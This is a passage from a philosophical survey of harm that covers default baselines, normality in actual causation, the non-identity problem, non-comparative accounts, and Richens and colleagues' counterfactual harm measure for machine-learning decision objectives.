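This seems right about how people talk, but it leaves the theory without a rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues ask what could make an action a legitimate default, and say there is little point in having defaults if any action will do. They also object to the "no treatment" baseline because a hospital could then avoid all harm by treating nobody. Richens and colleagues would not recommend treating nobody, since their decision rule counts benefits as well as harms. But anyone who wants to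 say the hospital harmed its patients has to switch back to the baseline of standard care.

Alice and the doctor both did everything that anyone could ask of them, but the robbery and the allergic reaction each left someone worse off than he had reason to expect. Both cases count as harm if the default depends on the victim's situation, but not if it depends on the agent's duties.

The disagreement reverses when the agent behaves badly but the victim ends up fine. Suppose Alice hacks into Bob's account and steals money, and Eve takes pity on Bob and gives him the same amount. Bob ends up with what he had before, so if that is the default, H1 fails and the theft did him no harm. Richens and colleagues count the theft as a harm by leaving out the effect that runs through Eve. They argue that the default utility could make it a harm only if Bob were entitled to expect more money than he ever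 had. Beckers and colleagues think that calling the theft harmful "regardless" of the repayment confuses harm with blame. But it is more natural to say that Eve made up for a harm than that she prevented the theft from being one.

### Defaults inside causation

H2 relies on a definition of actual causation, and some philosophers and computer scientists think causation needs defaults too. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2013) supports this view with pairs of *isomorphic* models, which have the same equations and differ only in what the variables stand for.

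In one of their examples, lightning strikes a forest and an arsonist drops a match. Either would have been enough to start a fire, so the equation is *F* = *L* ∨ *M*. In the other, an assassin decides not to poison a man's coffee, and the man's bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway. Either the assassin's restraint or the antidote would have been enough for the man to survive, so the equation has the same form: *V* = *R* ∨ *A*. It seems reasonable to call the match a cause of the fire, but most people would deny that the antidote caused the man to survive, because there was no poison. A definition that uses only the equations has to treat the antidote like the match. This is the same difficulty as with the golf clubs and the tip, except that people now disagree with the definition about causation, even before harm is considered.

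Halpern and Hitchcock also want to explain why people disagree about causes. A homeowner goes on holiday in hot, dry weather, her neighbour does not water her flowers, and they die. The flowers would have lived if it had rained or if the neighbour had watered them, but some philosophers count only the weather as a cause, while others count both the weather and the neighbour's neglect.

Halpern and Hitchcock solve this by adding a normality ranking to the model. A *world* is a complete assignment of values to the variables, and the ranking orders worlds from more to less normal, although it may leave some pairs unranked. To show that one event caused another, you need a *witness*, which is a world where the supposed cause is changed, perhaps along with some other variables, and the effect does not occur. According to *Combining Probabilistic, Causal, and Normative Reasoning in CP-logic* (2015),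 a witness less normal than the actual world does not count. The ranking also makes causation a matter of degree, since one event is a better cause than another if its most normal witness ranks higher.

They start from an older version of the Halpern-Pearl definition, which in some circumstances lets you give the other variables values they did not actually have. The witness for the match is then a world with no match, no lightning and no fire, which is normal. The witness for the antidote is a world in which the assassin poisons the coffee, the bodyguard does nothing and the man dies. If you rank a murder as less normal than what actually happened, you can exclude this witness, and the antidote is then not a cause.

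"Normal" here can mean what usually happens, what is required by morality, the law or an institution's policy, or how a heart or an engine should work. Halpern and Hitchcock group these meanings together partly because people often substitute one for another. They admit that this can go badly, as it did when schools once made left-handed children write with their right hands because most people did. They leave it to others to decide which kinds of norm should affect causal judgements. They note the worry that causation will become subjective if it depends on norms, but they think that once someone has chosen suitable variables, there should be an objective fact about which equations are correct. Two people can agree about what would have saved the flowers and still disagree about which worlds are more normal.

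Other theories of causation also use defaults. In *How to trace a causal process*, Gallow (2023) makes the rules for tracing a cause to its effects depend on which states count as defaults and which events depart from them.

A normality ranking could handle some of the cases for which Beckers and colleagues use H1. Nobody expects Batman to give away golf clubs, so one could rank the world with the gift as less normal than the actual one. Keeping the clubs would then not cause Robin to go without, and H2 would fail. In the United States, tipping is more normal than not tipping, so H2 would hold for the waiter. The robbery is harder to settle because the witness world contains an unusually generous gift while the actual world contains a crime, and it is unclear which world is more normal.

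The ranking does not help with the drowning soldier either. The witness for counting the officer as a cause of the death is a world where he attempts the rescue, neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. Most people would rank that world above one where an officer neglects his duty and an enemy shoots his soldier, so the officer would still count as a cause.

### The professor, the assistant and the pens

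Experiments also support the ranking. In 2008, Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser gave people a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but department policy requires professors to buy their own. One morning, a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later the receptionist needs to write down an important message and finds no pens left. Participants judged whether the professor had caused the problem and whether the assistant had.

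The problem would not have arisen if either person had left the pens alone, so both have the same role in the equations. But the participants were more willing to say that the professor had caused the problem. Halpern and Hitchcock cite the study as evidence that people are more likely to call an action a cause if it violates a policy.

*Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) shows how the ranking can reproduce this. The witness for the professor is a world where the assistant takes a pen and the professor does not, so everyone follows the policy. The witness for the assistant is a world where the professor breaks the policy and the assistant passes up a pen she was allowed to take. A ranking based on the policy puts the professor's witness higher, which makes the professor a better cause.

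A rival explanation is that the participants disapproved of the professor and wanted to blame him. The psychologist Mark Alicke has found that people are more likely to say that someone caused a bad outcome if they view that person negatively. But in 2009 Hitchcock and Knobe found a similar effect with norms about how things should function, which can apply to machines. Since it makes little sense to blame a machine, blame is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

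Even so, the experiments may provide little evidence about causation itself. People asked "who caused the problem?" may take the question to mean "who should answer for it?", and the professor is then the obvious answer. Halpern and Hitchcock themselves distinguish the factors that affect people's causal judgements from those that should.

### The case against defaults in causation

Blanchard and Schaffer (2017) argue in *Cause without Default* that causal models do not need defaults. On their view, the troublesome pairs look isomorphic because the cases are badly modelled. They attribute the influence of norms on people's judgements to how people think about alternatives in general, so this influence need not be part of causation.

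The antidote case supports them. The simple model doesn't distinguish a man who survives because there was no poison from a man who survives because an antidote neutralised it. Let *P* stand for poison in the coffee and add a variable *N* for its being neutralised, so that *N* = *P* ∧ *A* and *V* = ¬*P* ∨ *N*. There was no poison, so *P* and *N* are both 0. If you remove the antidote and hold any of the other variables at their actual values, the man still survives. The antidote is therefore not a cause, and reaching this result doesn't require ranking worlds. Adding the variable *K* had the same effect for Batman and the cannonball.

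Another of Halpern and Hitchcock's cases is harder to handle this way. Two bodyguards want to appear to have foiled a poisoning. One puts an antidote in their employer's drink, and the other adds poison only after seeing that the antidote is there. The employer survives. Most people, though not all, would deny that the antidote saved him, because without it there would have been no poison. But if you remove the antidote and hold the poison at its actual value, he dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of his survival. Adding *N* makes no difference, since the poison still kills him if nothing neutralises it. A normality ranking could exclude this witness, because a bodyguard who really poisons his employer is less normal than one who only pretends to. So better modelling reduces the need for defaults in causation but perhaps doesn't eliminate it.

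It can't distinguish the golf clubs case from the tip case. Adding variables for Batman's wallet, the shop and the waiter's pocket wouldn't help, because neither story contains anything like the missing poison. Batman's decision has the same kind of effect in both, and the cases differ only in what the other man could expect. That seems a good reason to put the default into the definition of harm, as Beckers and colleagues do, whatever the right view of causation is.

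### Whether the default makes harm circular

Richens and colleagues choose Alice's default according to what she is obligated to do. This rules out the natural explanation that it is wrong for the shop clerk to keep the clubs Bob has paid for because doing so harms him. We have to know that she owes him the clubs before we can say that she harms him by keeping them. Bradley has a related complaint about definitions that assume from the start that harming is wrong, which he calls "a moralistic fallacy".

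This matters for principles that make permissibility depend on harm, such as Mill's limit on state coercion. If harming people means giving them less than they are owed, then under his principle the state should enforce what people owe each other, but the principle doesn't specify what that is.

The circularity matters little in the clerk's case, because Bob's payment explains her obligation without any mention of harm. A promise to water the neighbour's flowers would do the same. The concept of harm is still useful for measuring how much Bob lost. Many injuries involve no circularity. If one man punches another, we can take leaving him alone as the default without a theory of duty, and harm can then help explain why the punch was wrong. The real difficulty is with omissions where the duty to act has no separate source. If you think a stranger must help a starving man *because* leaving him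 to starve would harm him, you cannot also use the duty to help as your reason for choosing the default.

One way out is to define the default by what usually happens instead of what ought to happen. Beckers and colleagues sometimes seem to do this, as when they point out that American waiters almost always get a tip. They also cite experiments in which Rigoli and colleagues gave people choices with the same structure and the same chances of winning money, but described one set as a low-value context and the other as a high-value context. People chose differently even though they knew the context did not affect their chances. Rigoli and colleagues think the context changed how much people valued the money. Beckers and colleagues reply that it could equally have changed the default, with people expecting less in the low-value context.

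But what usually happens can be unjust. Suppose a restaurant owner has always kept the waiters' tips. If the default is what usually happens, it is zero for these waiters, and the owner does them no harm by keeping tonight's tips. The obvious correction is to base the default on what the waiters ought to get, but that makes harm depend on obligation again. Beckers and colleagues call harm morally neutral, yet their reason for denying that Batman harmed Robin is that nothing suggests Robin is "entitled to expect" the clubs. They say that many factors go into a good default and give no general method for finding one.

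Beckers and colleagues reply to critics that a definition should not settle every dispute about harm, because many of these disputes are about the default. They give the example of a doctor who ends the life of a patient in great pain. People may agree about all the medical facts and still disagree about whether this harms the patient, because they compare the patient's death with different levels of well-being.

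Another of their examples is a hospital that uses an automated system to look for brain tumours in scans. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses a tumour that a surgeon could have removed, and the patient dies. Everyone agrees that the patient would probably have lived if a human had read the scan. The family says that the hospital harmed the patient. The hospital replies that using the system is the best policy available, so the only fair comparison is with other outcomes that could have occurred under that policy. Neither side need be wrong about causation. The definition shows that they disagree about which default to use, but it doesn't settle which is right. If the family's reason for its default is that the hospital owed the patient a human reading, the two sides would do better to argue about that directly.

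Not all disagreements about harm fit this pattern. Beckers et al. and Richens et al. agree about what happened when Eve robbed Bob, that Eve harmed him, and that Alice owed him nothing. They disagree about whether Alice harmed him, and choosing a different number for the default would not settle this, because they disagree about whether the default should describe what Alice does or how Bob fares.

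## A child who could only have been born ill: harm without comparison

Bob exists whether or not Alice gives him her golf clubs, so we can ask how well off he would otherwise have been. But some decisions determine who will exist, and for those decisions this question may have no useful answer.

Suppose a woman has a temporary illness. Any child she conceives now will have a painful condition for life, but in two months she will be well and could conceive a healthy child. She does not wait and has a son, Leo. He is often in pain, though his life is well worth living. Most people would say she should have waited because of what the condition does to her child.

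But if she had waited, a different egg and sperm would have combined, and Leo would never have existed. He would not have been better off, so the counterfactual comparative account implies that his mother did not harm him. This is the *non-identity problem*, which the philosophers Derek Parfit and Gregory Kavka drew attention to in the early 1980s.

Harman (2009), in *Harming as Causing Harm*, describes a larger-scale case, in which a lax policy on nuclear waste will give many people cancer several hundred years from now. The policy also changes which jobs exist and who meets whom, so the people who get cancer would not have existed without it. The problem also arises in court. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, most courts have rejected claims by children with serious genetic disorders whose parents received no proper warning from their doctors.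 The children can't show that the negligence made them worse off, because without it they would not have been born.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can compare a life with never existing. David Heyd thinks such comparisons make no sense, and concludes that creating people cannot harm them even if their lives are dreadful. Others allow the comparison, so they can say that a child whose life is worse than nothing would have been better off never existing. As Harman points out, a child like Leo is not worse off for existing on either view. He is better off if the comparison makes sense, and neither better nor worse off if it doesn't.

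Some philosophers accept that Leo's mother did nothing wrong. David Boonin argues that our intuition misleads us because when people have a low quality of life, someone has usually made them worse off, and we forget that this case is an exception. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry replies that people who have the exception clearly in mind still find such choices wrong. Parfit thought such choices could be wrong without being worse for anyone, because it is better if the people who exist have better lives, whoever they are. This explains why the mother should have waited, but the explanation doesn't depend on anything she did to Leo.

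Another approach keeps the comparison but applies it to "the woman's first child", whoever that is, rather than to Leo. Her first child would have been healthier if she had waited, because that child would have been someone else. Parfit considered this idea and set it aside, because no familiar moral principle uses a fact about that description to judge what she did. The approach also gives Leo himself no grounds for complaint.

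### Causing a bad state

Non-comparative accounts try to explain Leo's complaint without claiming that he could have had a better life. On these accounts, his mother harmed him by causing him to be in a state that is bad in itself. Gardner (2014) rejects this view but thinks harm may still explain what is wrong in non-identity cases.

Harman defends a version on which you harm people if you cause them pain, mental or physical discomfort, disease, deformity, disability or death. She offers this as a sufficient condition and allows that there are other ways to harm. Leo's mother caused him pain and disease, so she harmed him.

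Surgery looks like a counterexample, since a surgeon who removes a swollen appendix also causes pain and injury. Harman (2004), in *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?*, replies that we really know only that the surgeon acted permissibly. He did harm the patient, but to prevent a greater harm.

Harman does not think Leo's mother is justified by having given him a life worth living, even if she too did more good than harm. Harman describes a man whose years in a Nazi concentration camp deepened his understanding so much that his life went better overall, and who doesn't wish that the Nazis had spared him. The Nazis still wronged him by harming him, and would have done so even if they had foreseen the benefit. The defence is weaker still for Leo's mother, because by waiting she could have given another child the same kinds of benefit without the pain. The benefits were therefore no reason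 to conceive when she did.

On this account, all parents harm their children, because every child will sometimes be ill or in pain. Harman accepts this. She thinks ordinary parents have a justification, since the harms are moderate, the benefits to the child are large, and the parents could not have created a child who would escape such harms. But she thinks nothing could justify conceiving a child who will suffer a year of total agony. A threshold lies somewhere between these cases, and she suggests that people put it in different places and so disagree about whether a woman who can only have deaf children may have one.

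### A broken arm and a bar of gold

Seana Shiffrin also describes cases in which she thinks people are harmed even though they end up better off overall. In one, a rescuer has to break someone's arm to save her life. In another, someone drops a gold bar from the sky as a gift, and it hits the recipient on the head.

She distinguishes the two cases because the rescuer prevents a greater harm, whereas the gold only provides a benefit. Shiffrin (2012), *Harm and Its Moral Significance*, considers a patient who benefits from harmful surgery she never consented to. The patient may be glad of the benefit and still be entitled to compensation for the harm, but the person rescued could not reasonably ask for any. Leo's case is more like the gold, because his mother did not save him from anything by conceiving him.

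Shiffrin proposes that a harm is a condition so foreign to a person that it clashes substantially with her will, or opens a severe gulf between her will and the condition. Her account explains why broken limbs and disabilities belong on the same list, which Harman's list alone does not explain. Leo's pain will presumably count as a harm once he is old enough to want things that it prevents, but it is less clear that it counts while he is a newborn.

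In *Harm*, Michael Rabenberg (2015) argues that Shiffrin's proposal excludes clear cases of harm. Mice probably have no wills, but people can harm them. If someone breaks your arm while you are unconscious and mends it before you wake, he harms you without interfering with your will. Shiffrin could reply that you would have objected if you had been able to, but Rabenberg then describes a man so depressed that he has no wishes and would not object even if he could. Breaking his arm would still harm him. The proposal also seems to count too much as harm, since a child told to stop playing in the mud may find this violently opposed to her will.

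These objections count against Shiffrin's explanation of what makes a state bad, but not against the point of her cases, which is that someone can suffer a harm and be better off for it.

### Half a fortune and the comparison with the past

Suppose a thief steals half of a billionaire's fortune. The billionaire is still extremely rich and in perfect health, so she is not in a bad state, and a purely non-comparative account implies that she is not harmed. Shiffrin accepts something like this for small losses, and denies that a billionaire who accidentally loses $1,000 is harmed. She might count the theft of half a fortune as a harm, because it could clash with the owner's will and because her list of harms includes "significant losses", but identifying a loss requires a comparison with what the person had before.

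Rabenberg thinks that losing even $1,000 harms the billionaire, though only slightly. If someone steals the money, the billionaire is also wronged, but it would be odd if that turned a harmless loss into a harmful one. Unruh describes a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. The professor is still very intelligent but has lost something, and Unruh notes that people can often claim compensation for losses when they could not claim it for benefits they never received.

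The past is the natural baseline for such cases, although it seemed to imply that a doctor harms a patient whose decline he slows. Unruh answers by separating *suffering harm* from *harming*. The patient suffers harm because she is getting worse, but it doesn't follow that the doctor is responsible. The patient whose recovery someone delays also suffers harm, since she is worse off than before she fell ill.

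Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, revives the past baseline to define harming. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off than before. The disease causes the patient's decline and the doctor does not, so only the disease harms her. The thief harms the billionaire because he causes her to have less than she had.

Leo's case is a problem for any account that compares a person only with their own past. He has had his condition from the start, so he has never been better off. The philosopher David Velleman accepts that someone in this position has not been harmed, but this is hard to believe of a person in constant pain.

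Matthew Hanser argues instead that a harm is something that happens to a person, not a state she is in. Lee's *In Defense of the State-Based Account of Harming* summarises suffering harm, on this view, as losing a basic good or being prevented from receiving one. The professor loses some of her intelligence, so she suffers harm however clever she remains. The billionaire suffers harm if wealth is a basic good, or if losing it costs her one. Leo never had good health to lose, but one could say that his condition prevents him from having it. His mother's decision did not prevent him from having it, since he would not have existed if she had waited. Consistent with this, Hanser denied in an earlier paper that a mother in a similar case is responsible for the circumstances that cause the defect. Harman objects that you still have a reason not to act if an illness you did not cause means that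 acting will lead to a bad result.

Lee argues that Hanser's account is at best a version of the view Hanser rejects. An event counts as suffering harm only because it puts the person in a harmed state, so we still need to know which states those are.

Unruh combines two answers. On her *hybrid account*, people suffer harm if and only if either things are going badly for them (ill-being) or their well-being is lower than it was before. Leo satisfies the first condition, and the professor and the billionaire satisfy the second. Leo's ill-being must consist in his pain or his worst days, since his life as a whole is worth living. This fits Unruh's aim of defining harm in some respect rather than harm overall.

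Unruh argues that the account is more than two definitions joined by an "or", because both conditions pick out people whose welfare is adversely affected. Johansson and Risberg leave this notion unanalysed. It is difficult to say what Leo's welfare was before anything affected it.

### Death

An account that defines harm by a bad state in the victim has trouble with death if dying is simply ceasing to exist, as Pitcovski assumes in *Explaining Harm* (2022). Harman puts death on her list, and she includes early death because a healthy life has a normal length. This correctly classifies a death at twenty, but it compares a short life with a longer one.

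At first sight, the past baseline does no better, because a dead person has no level of well-being that could be lower than before. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg raised this objection against the hybrid account. *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2024) gives three possible replies. One concedes that death is strictly the prevention of a benefit rather than a harm, though often a terrible wrong. This is a large concession, because it implies that an assassin wrongs his victim without strictly harming her. Another reply borrows Harman's list of bad states, and so inherits the difficulty of saying which bad state death is.

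Her second reply is that people's prospects are part of how well off they are now. A flourishing life that is about to end is worse than one that will continue, so a dying person is already worse off than before. But Shiffrin had objected to a similar argument in another case. Suppose Harry is about to help you and someone stops him. You can say that you have lost the prospect of his help, but you mean that you would have been better off if he had gone ahead. You are then comparing your situation with what would have happened, rather than with the past. Appealing to the dying person's prospects seems to involve the same comparison.

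| Account | Leo's condition | Death | Half a fortune stolen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better off without the event | No harm | Harm | Harm |
| Bad state from a list | Harm | Harm, if death is a bad state | No harm from the loss alone |
| Clash with the will | Harm, once he has a will | Usually harm | Probably harm |
| Loss or prevention of a basic good | Perhaps harm, but not done by his mother | Harm | Harm, if it costs her a basic good |
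| Worse off than before | No harm | Harm only if prospects count | Harm |
| Hybrid | Harm | Depends on the reply chosen | Harm |

### Thresholds as baselines

Harman considers the objection that nothing is good or bad for a person except by being better or worse than something else. She replies that even if this is true, the comparison need not be with what would otherwise have happened. She proposes a healthy bodily and mental state as the "point of comparison", so that a state is bad if it is worse in some way than the normal healthy state for a member of one's species.

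So this version of the non-comparative account does have a baseline. Unlike the others, it is the same for everyone and doesn't depend on what the agent could have done, so it can be applied to Leo. Beckers and colleagues' default utility plays the same role, but their definition also requires that the person could have been better off, and Leo could not.

This doesn't refute Harman, who needs only to avoid the particular comparison that implies Leo wasn't harmed. But it does mean her account has to address how to choose a baseline. Shiffrin asks why a standard of health should cover harms that need not damage anyone's health, and doubts that such a standard captures what is harmful about rape. Other philosophers set the baseline at a normal quality of life or at a decent minimum, and each choice needs a defence.

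A single threshold for overall welfare would miss some harms. Shiffrin points out that a billionaire who breaks her leg is harmed, even though she may stay far above any minimum. One could set separate thresholds for health, friendship, intelligence and so on, and Rabenberg considers a version in which they also vary with a person's projects and stage of life. This would handle more cases, but so many adjustable thresholds would make it easy to fit the account to whatever verdict one already had.

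The objection is weakest when the state is pain. Severe pain would be bad even if everyone had it, whereas deafness seems bad largely by comparison with hearing, and people disagree about how bad it is. Leo's case therefore supports a non-comparative account better than Harman's own example of a child born deaf.

### How bad the harm is

A theory of harm should also explain why some harms are worse than others. For an account with a threshold, the natural measure is how far the person falls below it, but that uses the threshold as a baseline. We can again assess pain without a baseline, since it has its own intensity and duration.

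Harman thinks deafening a hearing child is worse than conceiving a deaf one. Both acts cause deafness, but the first also deprives the child of a life in which he can hear. She therefore disagrees with Parfit about two medical programmes that would each prevent 1,000 cases of a disability. One treats pregnant women, and the other finds women with a temporary condition so that they can postpone conceiving. Parfit thinks it doesn't matter which programme we choose. Harman thinks the first does more good, because it spares particular children a disability they would otherwise have had. On her view, an act can harm someone without making him worse off than he would otherwise have been, but that comparison still affects how serious the harm is.

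The hybrid account has trouble with severity because of its past baseline. Cesar's well-being is 0. A pill raises it to 10 for a while, then it falls to 1 and stays there. Without the pill, it would have stayed at 0. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg object that Cesar seems to suffer a loss of 9 that lasts much longer than his gain of 10, so the harm exceeds the benefit. Unruh replies that Cesar is harmed when his well-being drops, but that the pill doesn't cause the drop, just as a painkiller doesn't cause the headache that returns when it wears off. She adds that someone deciding whether to take the pill should compare with the time before it, when Cesar's well-being was 0. That is sensible advice, but it means that even "worse than before" requires choosing which earlier time to compare with.

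The counterfactual account measures severity simply, but not always correctly. In Pitcovski's example, an army will torture a whole town for life unless the townspeople execute one person and leave the body outside the walls by midnight. They hold a lottery, Joseph loses, and they give him a painful poison that kills him. Suppose we want to measure how bad his death was for him, apart from the pain that came before it. If the nearest world without his death is one where he wins the lottery, the comparison wrongly includes the pain of the poison. If it is one where he survives the poison, there is no body, and the army tortures him along with everyone else, so his death appears to benefit him. An intervention in a causal model would give the second answer unless the modeller also held the army's response fixed.

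### What "causes a bad state" leaves open

Johansson and Risberg classify Harman, Shiffrin, Hanser and Gardner as defenders of *causal accounts*, on which to harm someone is to cause a bad state. These accounts need a theory of causation as well as a theory of bad states. Zhou declines to choose a theory of causation and relies on common-sense judgements about causes. This keeps his account independent of disputes about causation, but leaves it without a method for cases where common-sense judgements conflict.

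Harman assumes that an action causes anything that would not have happened without it. Leo would not have been in pain if his mother had not conceived him, so she caused his pain. By the same test, his great-grandmother also caused it when she conceived his grandfather. Harman can say that his great-grandmother had a justification, but she and many other people would still count as having harmed Leo.

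Harman also has to deal with people who improve a bad state without curing it. Suppose a surgeon removes some of the fatty tissue that makes a patient nearly blind, leaving him with moderately poor sight. The surgeon caused the patient to have moderately poor sight, which is a bad state. Harman replies that the surgeon did not cause the patient to be *visually impaired*, because the patient already was, and only general states such as being disabled belong on her list. But then a man who worsens someone's already poor sight by hitting him with a bottle does not cause an impairment either. To count this as a harm, Harman suggests that you also harm someone if you cause her to be in a particular bad state *rather than* a better one.

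The new condition compares two states of the same person, so it cannot apply to Leo, who could not have been in a better state. Harman therefore needs the list to cover Leo and a comparison to cover the man with the bottle. This makes her account look much like a hybrid, although its two parts describe ways of harming someone, while Unruh's describe ways of suffering harm.

Rabenberg thinks Harman's list still counts some acts as harmful when they are not. Suppose you have lost an arm, and a magician gives you a new one that often goes numb and hurts when you raise it. The new arm causes pain you did not have before, so on Harman's account the magician harmed you. Harman could reply that he is like the surgeon, who does a lesser harm to relieve a greater one. Rabenberg finds it implausible that the magician harmed you at all, and thinks the mistake is to judge a state without asking how it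 came about.

Actual causation lets a modeller hold some facts fixed, which offers a way to restore the comparison for Leo. If the modeller holds his existence fixed and has his mother wait until she is well, Leo is healthy. On this model, conceiving early caused him to be ill rather than healthy. The philosopher James Woodward similarly compared people like Leo with an "unattainable" situation in which they exist without the harm. Harman warns that this comparison may beg the question against anyone who thinks it matters that the situation is unattainable.

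The result also depends on the model. If the equation makes Leo's illness depend on his mother's health at conception, holding his existence fixed gives a healthy Leo. If the condition is in the genes of the egg he came from, a modeller could reasonably write that Leo is ill whenever he exists. Then no choice of facts to hold fixed gives a healthy Leo, and the only alternative for comparison is a world without him.

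## Two treatments with the same survival rate: counterfactual harm in machine learning

Unlike Leo's mother, who made one decision about one child, doctors and the algorithms that advise them choose treatments for many people without knowing how each will respond. A definition of harm meant to guide them therefore has to work with probabilities. Richens and colleagues designed such a definition and introduced it with two imaginary treatments.

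Half the patients with a certain disease die without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive (60% + 20%). Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%, so its survival rate is also 80%. An algorithm that looks only at survival rates would rate the two treatments equally. According to Richens and colleagues, doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because everyone who dies after taking it would have died anyway. Treatment 2 kills some patients who would have recovered on their own.

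### The formula for counterfactual harm

Let *a* be the action taken, *x* the circumstances, *y* the outcome and *U* the utility of the person affected. Let *a*₀ be the default action and *Y*(*a*₀) the outcome that the default would have produced. The harm done by *a* is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ *P*(*Y*(*a*₀) = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) × max(0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)),

where the sum runs over every outcome *y*′ that the default might have produced. The probability comes from the same three steps as the counterfactual about Maria's illness. The "max" means that only losses count. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit. To find the *expected* harm of an action before taking it, you average *h* over the outcomes the action might have.

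If survival has utility 1 and death has utility 0, the expected harm of a treatment is the probability that a patient dies with it and would have lived without it. The survival rates don't determine this probability, so Richens and colleagues write a causal model in which each patient has or lacks three hidden traits:

- Half the patients are robust, which means they recover if nobody treats them.
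- 40% are resistant to treatment 1. They survive it only if they are robust.
- 20% are allergic to treatment 2. It kills them, robust or not.

A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust. She would also have died without treatment, so treatment 1 does no harm. Treatment 2 harms the patients who are both robust and allergic. If the traits are independent, they make up 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 of all patients.

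| | Survive | Die, but would have lived untreated | Live, but would have died untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0 | 30% |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 10% | 40% |

The figure of 10% depends on the independence assumption. If only patients who were going to die anyway had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody. If only robust patients had it, treatment 2 would harm 20% of patients. The survival rate would be 80% in every case, so a trial could put limits on the harm but could not measure it. The figure of zero for treatment 1 doesn't require independence, only the stipulation that the treatment never makes anyone worse.

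### Benefit minus harm

As the last two columns of the table illustrate, an action's expected benefit minus its expected harm always equals its expected utility minus the expected utility of the default. For treatment 1 the difference is 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Both equal the rise in survival from 0.5 to 0.8. This holds because either the gain or the loss is zero for each patient, so subtracting the loss from the gain leaves the difference in utility.

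It follows that an agent who maximises expected utility will accept any amount of extra harm in return for an equal amount of extra benefit. To change this, Richens and colleagues replace the utility *U* with a *harm-penalised utility*,

*V* = *U* − λ*h*,

where the weight λ expresses how averse the agent is to doing harm. Since *U* already counts each loss once, an agent with weight λ demands 1 + λ units of benefit for each unit of harm.

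Treatment 1 scores 0.8 on this objective and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so the agent chooses treatment 1 for any positive weight λ. If only treatment 2 is available, the agent compares that treatment's score with 0.5 for doing nothing, and withholds it only if λ is above 3. Treatment 2 saves four patients for each one it kills who would otherwise have lived, and an agent with λ above 3 requires a higher ratio.

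### An investment assistant

Harm aversion can recommend different actions from ordinary caution about risk, though the two can look alike. In another example from Richens and colleagues, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by any number *K* up to 20, make a trade that adds exactly $10 to whatever she would have received, or cancel the investment and give her back the $80.

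An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20. If Alice would have lost $100, she now loses $2,000.

The usual remedy in finance is to subtract a penalty for variance. With a small penalty, the assistant still multiplies the investment, though by less. Once the penalty passes about 0.0031 per squared dollar, the assistant cancels the investment. It never makes the clever trade at any penalty, even though the trade would leave Alice $10 better off however the market moves. The trade doesn't reduce the variance, and the penalty treats the market's ups and downs as if the assistant were responsible for them.

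A harm-averse assistant compares each option with leaving the investment alone. By this comparison the trade does no harm, but cancelling does, because Alice would often have received more than $80. The assistant therefore never cancels, and it makes the trade if its weight λ is above about 12.

But if λ is below about 12, the harm-averse assistant multiplies the investment by 20, just like the assistant that ignores harm. The expected harm is about $158 and the expected gain is $1,900, so λ = 10 isn't enough to stop it. Someone who would be ruined by losing $2,000 needs protection from risk as well as from harm. Her utility function could provide this by weighting large losses more heavily, but the example measures utility in dollars.

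### Objectives that use only outcomes

A designer could make an algorithm prefer treatment 1 without using counterfactuals, by penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1. The resulting objective depends only on the circumstances, the action and the outcome. Richens and colleagues call such objectives *factual*. Expected utility is factual, and so is a reward learned from human feedback if it depends only on those three things.

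The main theorem is that no factual objective avoids needless harm in every environment. An action is *strictly harmful* if some other action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. An objective is strictly harmful if maximising it can lead an agent to choose such an action. Suppose the default and two other actions overlap in value, meaning that the best result of each is better than the worst result of any other. Then for every factual objective, some change in how actions produce outcomes makes the objective strictly harmful, even if the agent retrains after the change. The harm-penalised objective is never strictly harmful if λ is positive, because an action with at least as much utility and less harm would get a higher score.

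The proof uses pairs of models with identical statistics and different harms. Take two drugs, A and B. Each kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it and cures everyone else, and half of all patients would recover untreated. Allergy to B is independent of robustness, so B harms 10% of patients. Allergy to A follows a different pattern in each of two possible worlds:

| | Survive with A | Survive with B | Harm from A | Harm from B |
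|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only patients who would have died untreated are allergic to A | 80% | 80% | 0 | 10% |
| Only patients who would have recovered untreated are allergic to A | 80% | 80% | 20% | 10% |

To avoid needless harm, an agent that must pick one of the drugs should choose A in the top row and B in the bottom row. But a factual objective depends only on how often each outcome follows each action, which is the same in both rows. It therefore ranks the drugs the same way in both, and its ranking is wrong in at least one. Richens and colleagues show how to build such a pair of worlds for any utility function that meets their condition.

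The theorem does not hold for an objective that rewards only the default action. Such an objective is factual, but it is never strictly harmful, because the default does no harm compared with itself. The proof leaves out this case because the agent in it chooses only between the other actions. This exception does not help patients, since an agent with this objective would leave half of them to die.

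The result also presupposes the definition of harm. Whichever drug the agent picks, as many patients survive in one row as in the other. Someone who thinks that only the distribution of outcomes matters will therefore see no relevant difference between these worlds, and will not think that a factual objective has missed anything. Those who agree with the doctors about treatments 1 and 2 will think the difference matters, but the theorem is not a further argument for that view.

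The theorem also assumes that the harm-penalised agent knows the causal model. Retraining doesn't help an agent with a factual objective, because the data look the same in both worlds. They would look the same to a harm-penalised agent too, so it chooses correctly only because the theorem assumes it has the right model. Richens and colleagues accept that nobody is likely to have the true model in a complex domain, and suggest using an upper limit on the harm instead. In the example, this would not identify the safer drug, because the upper limit is 20% for both.

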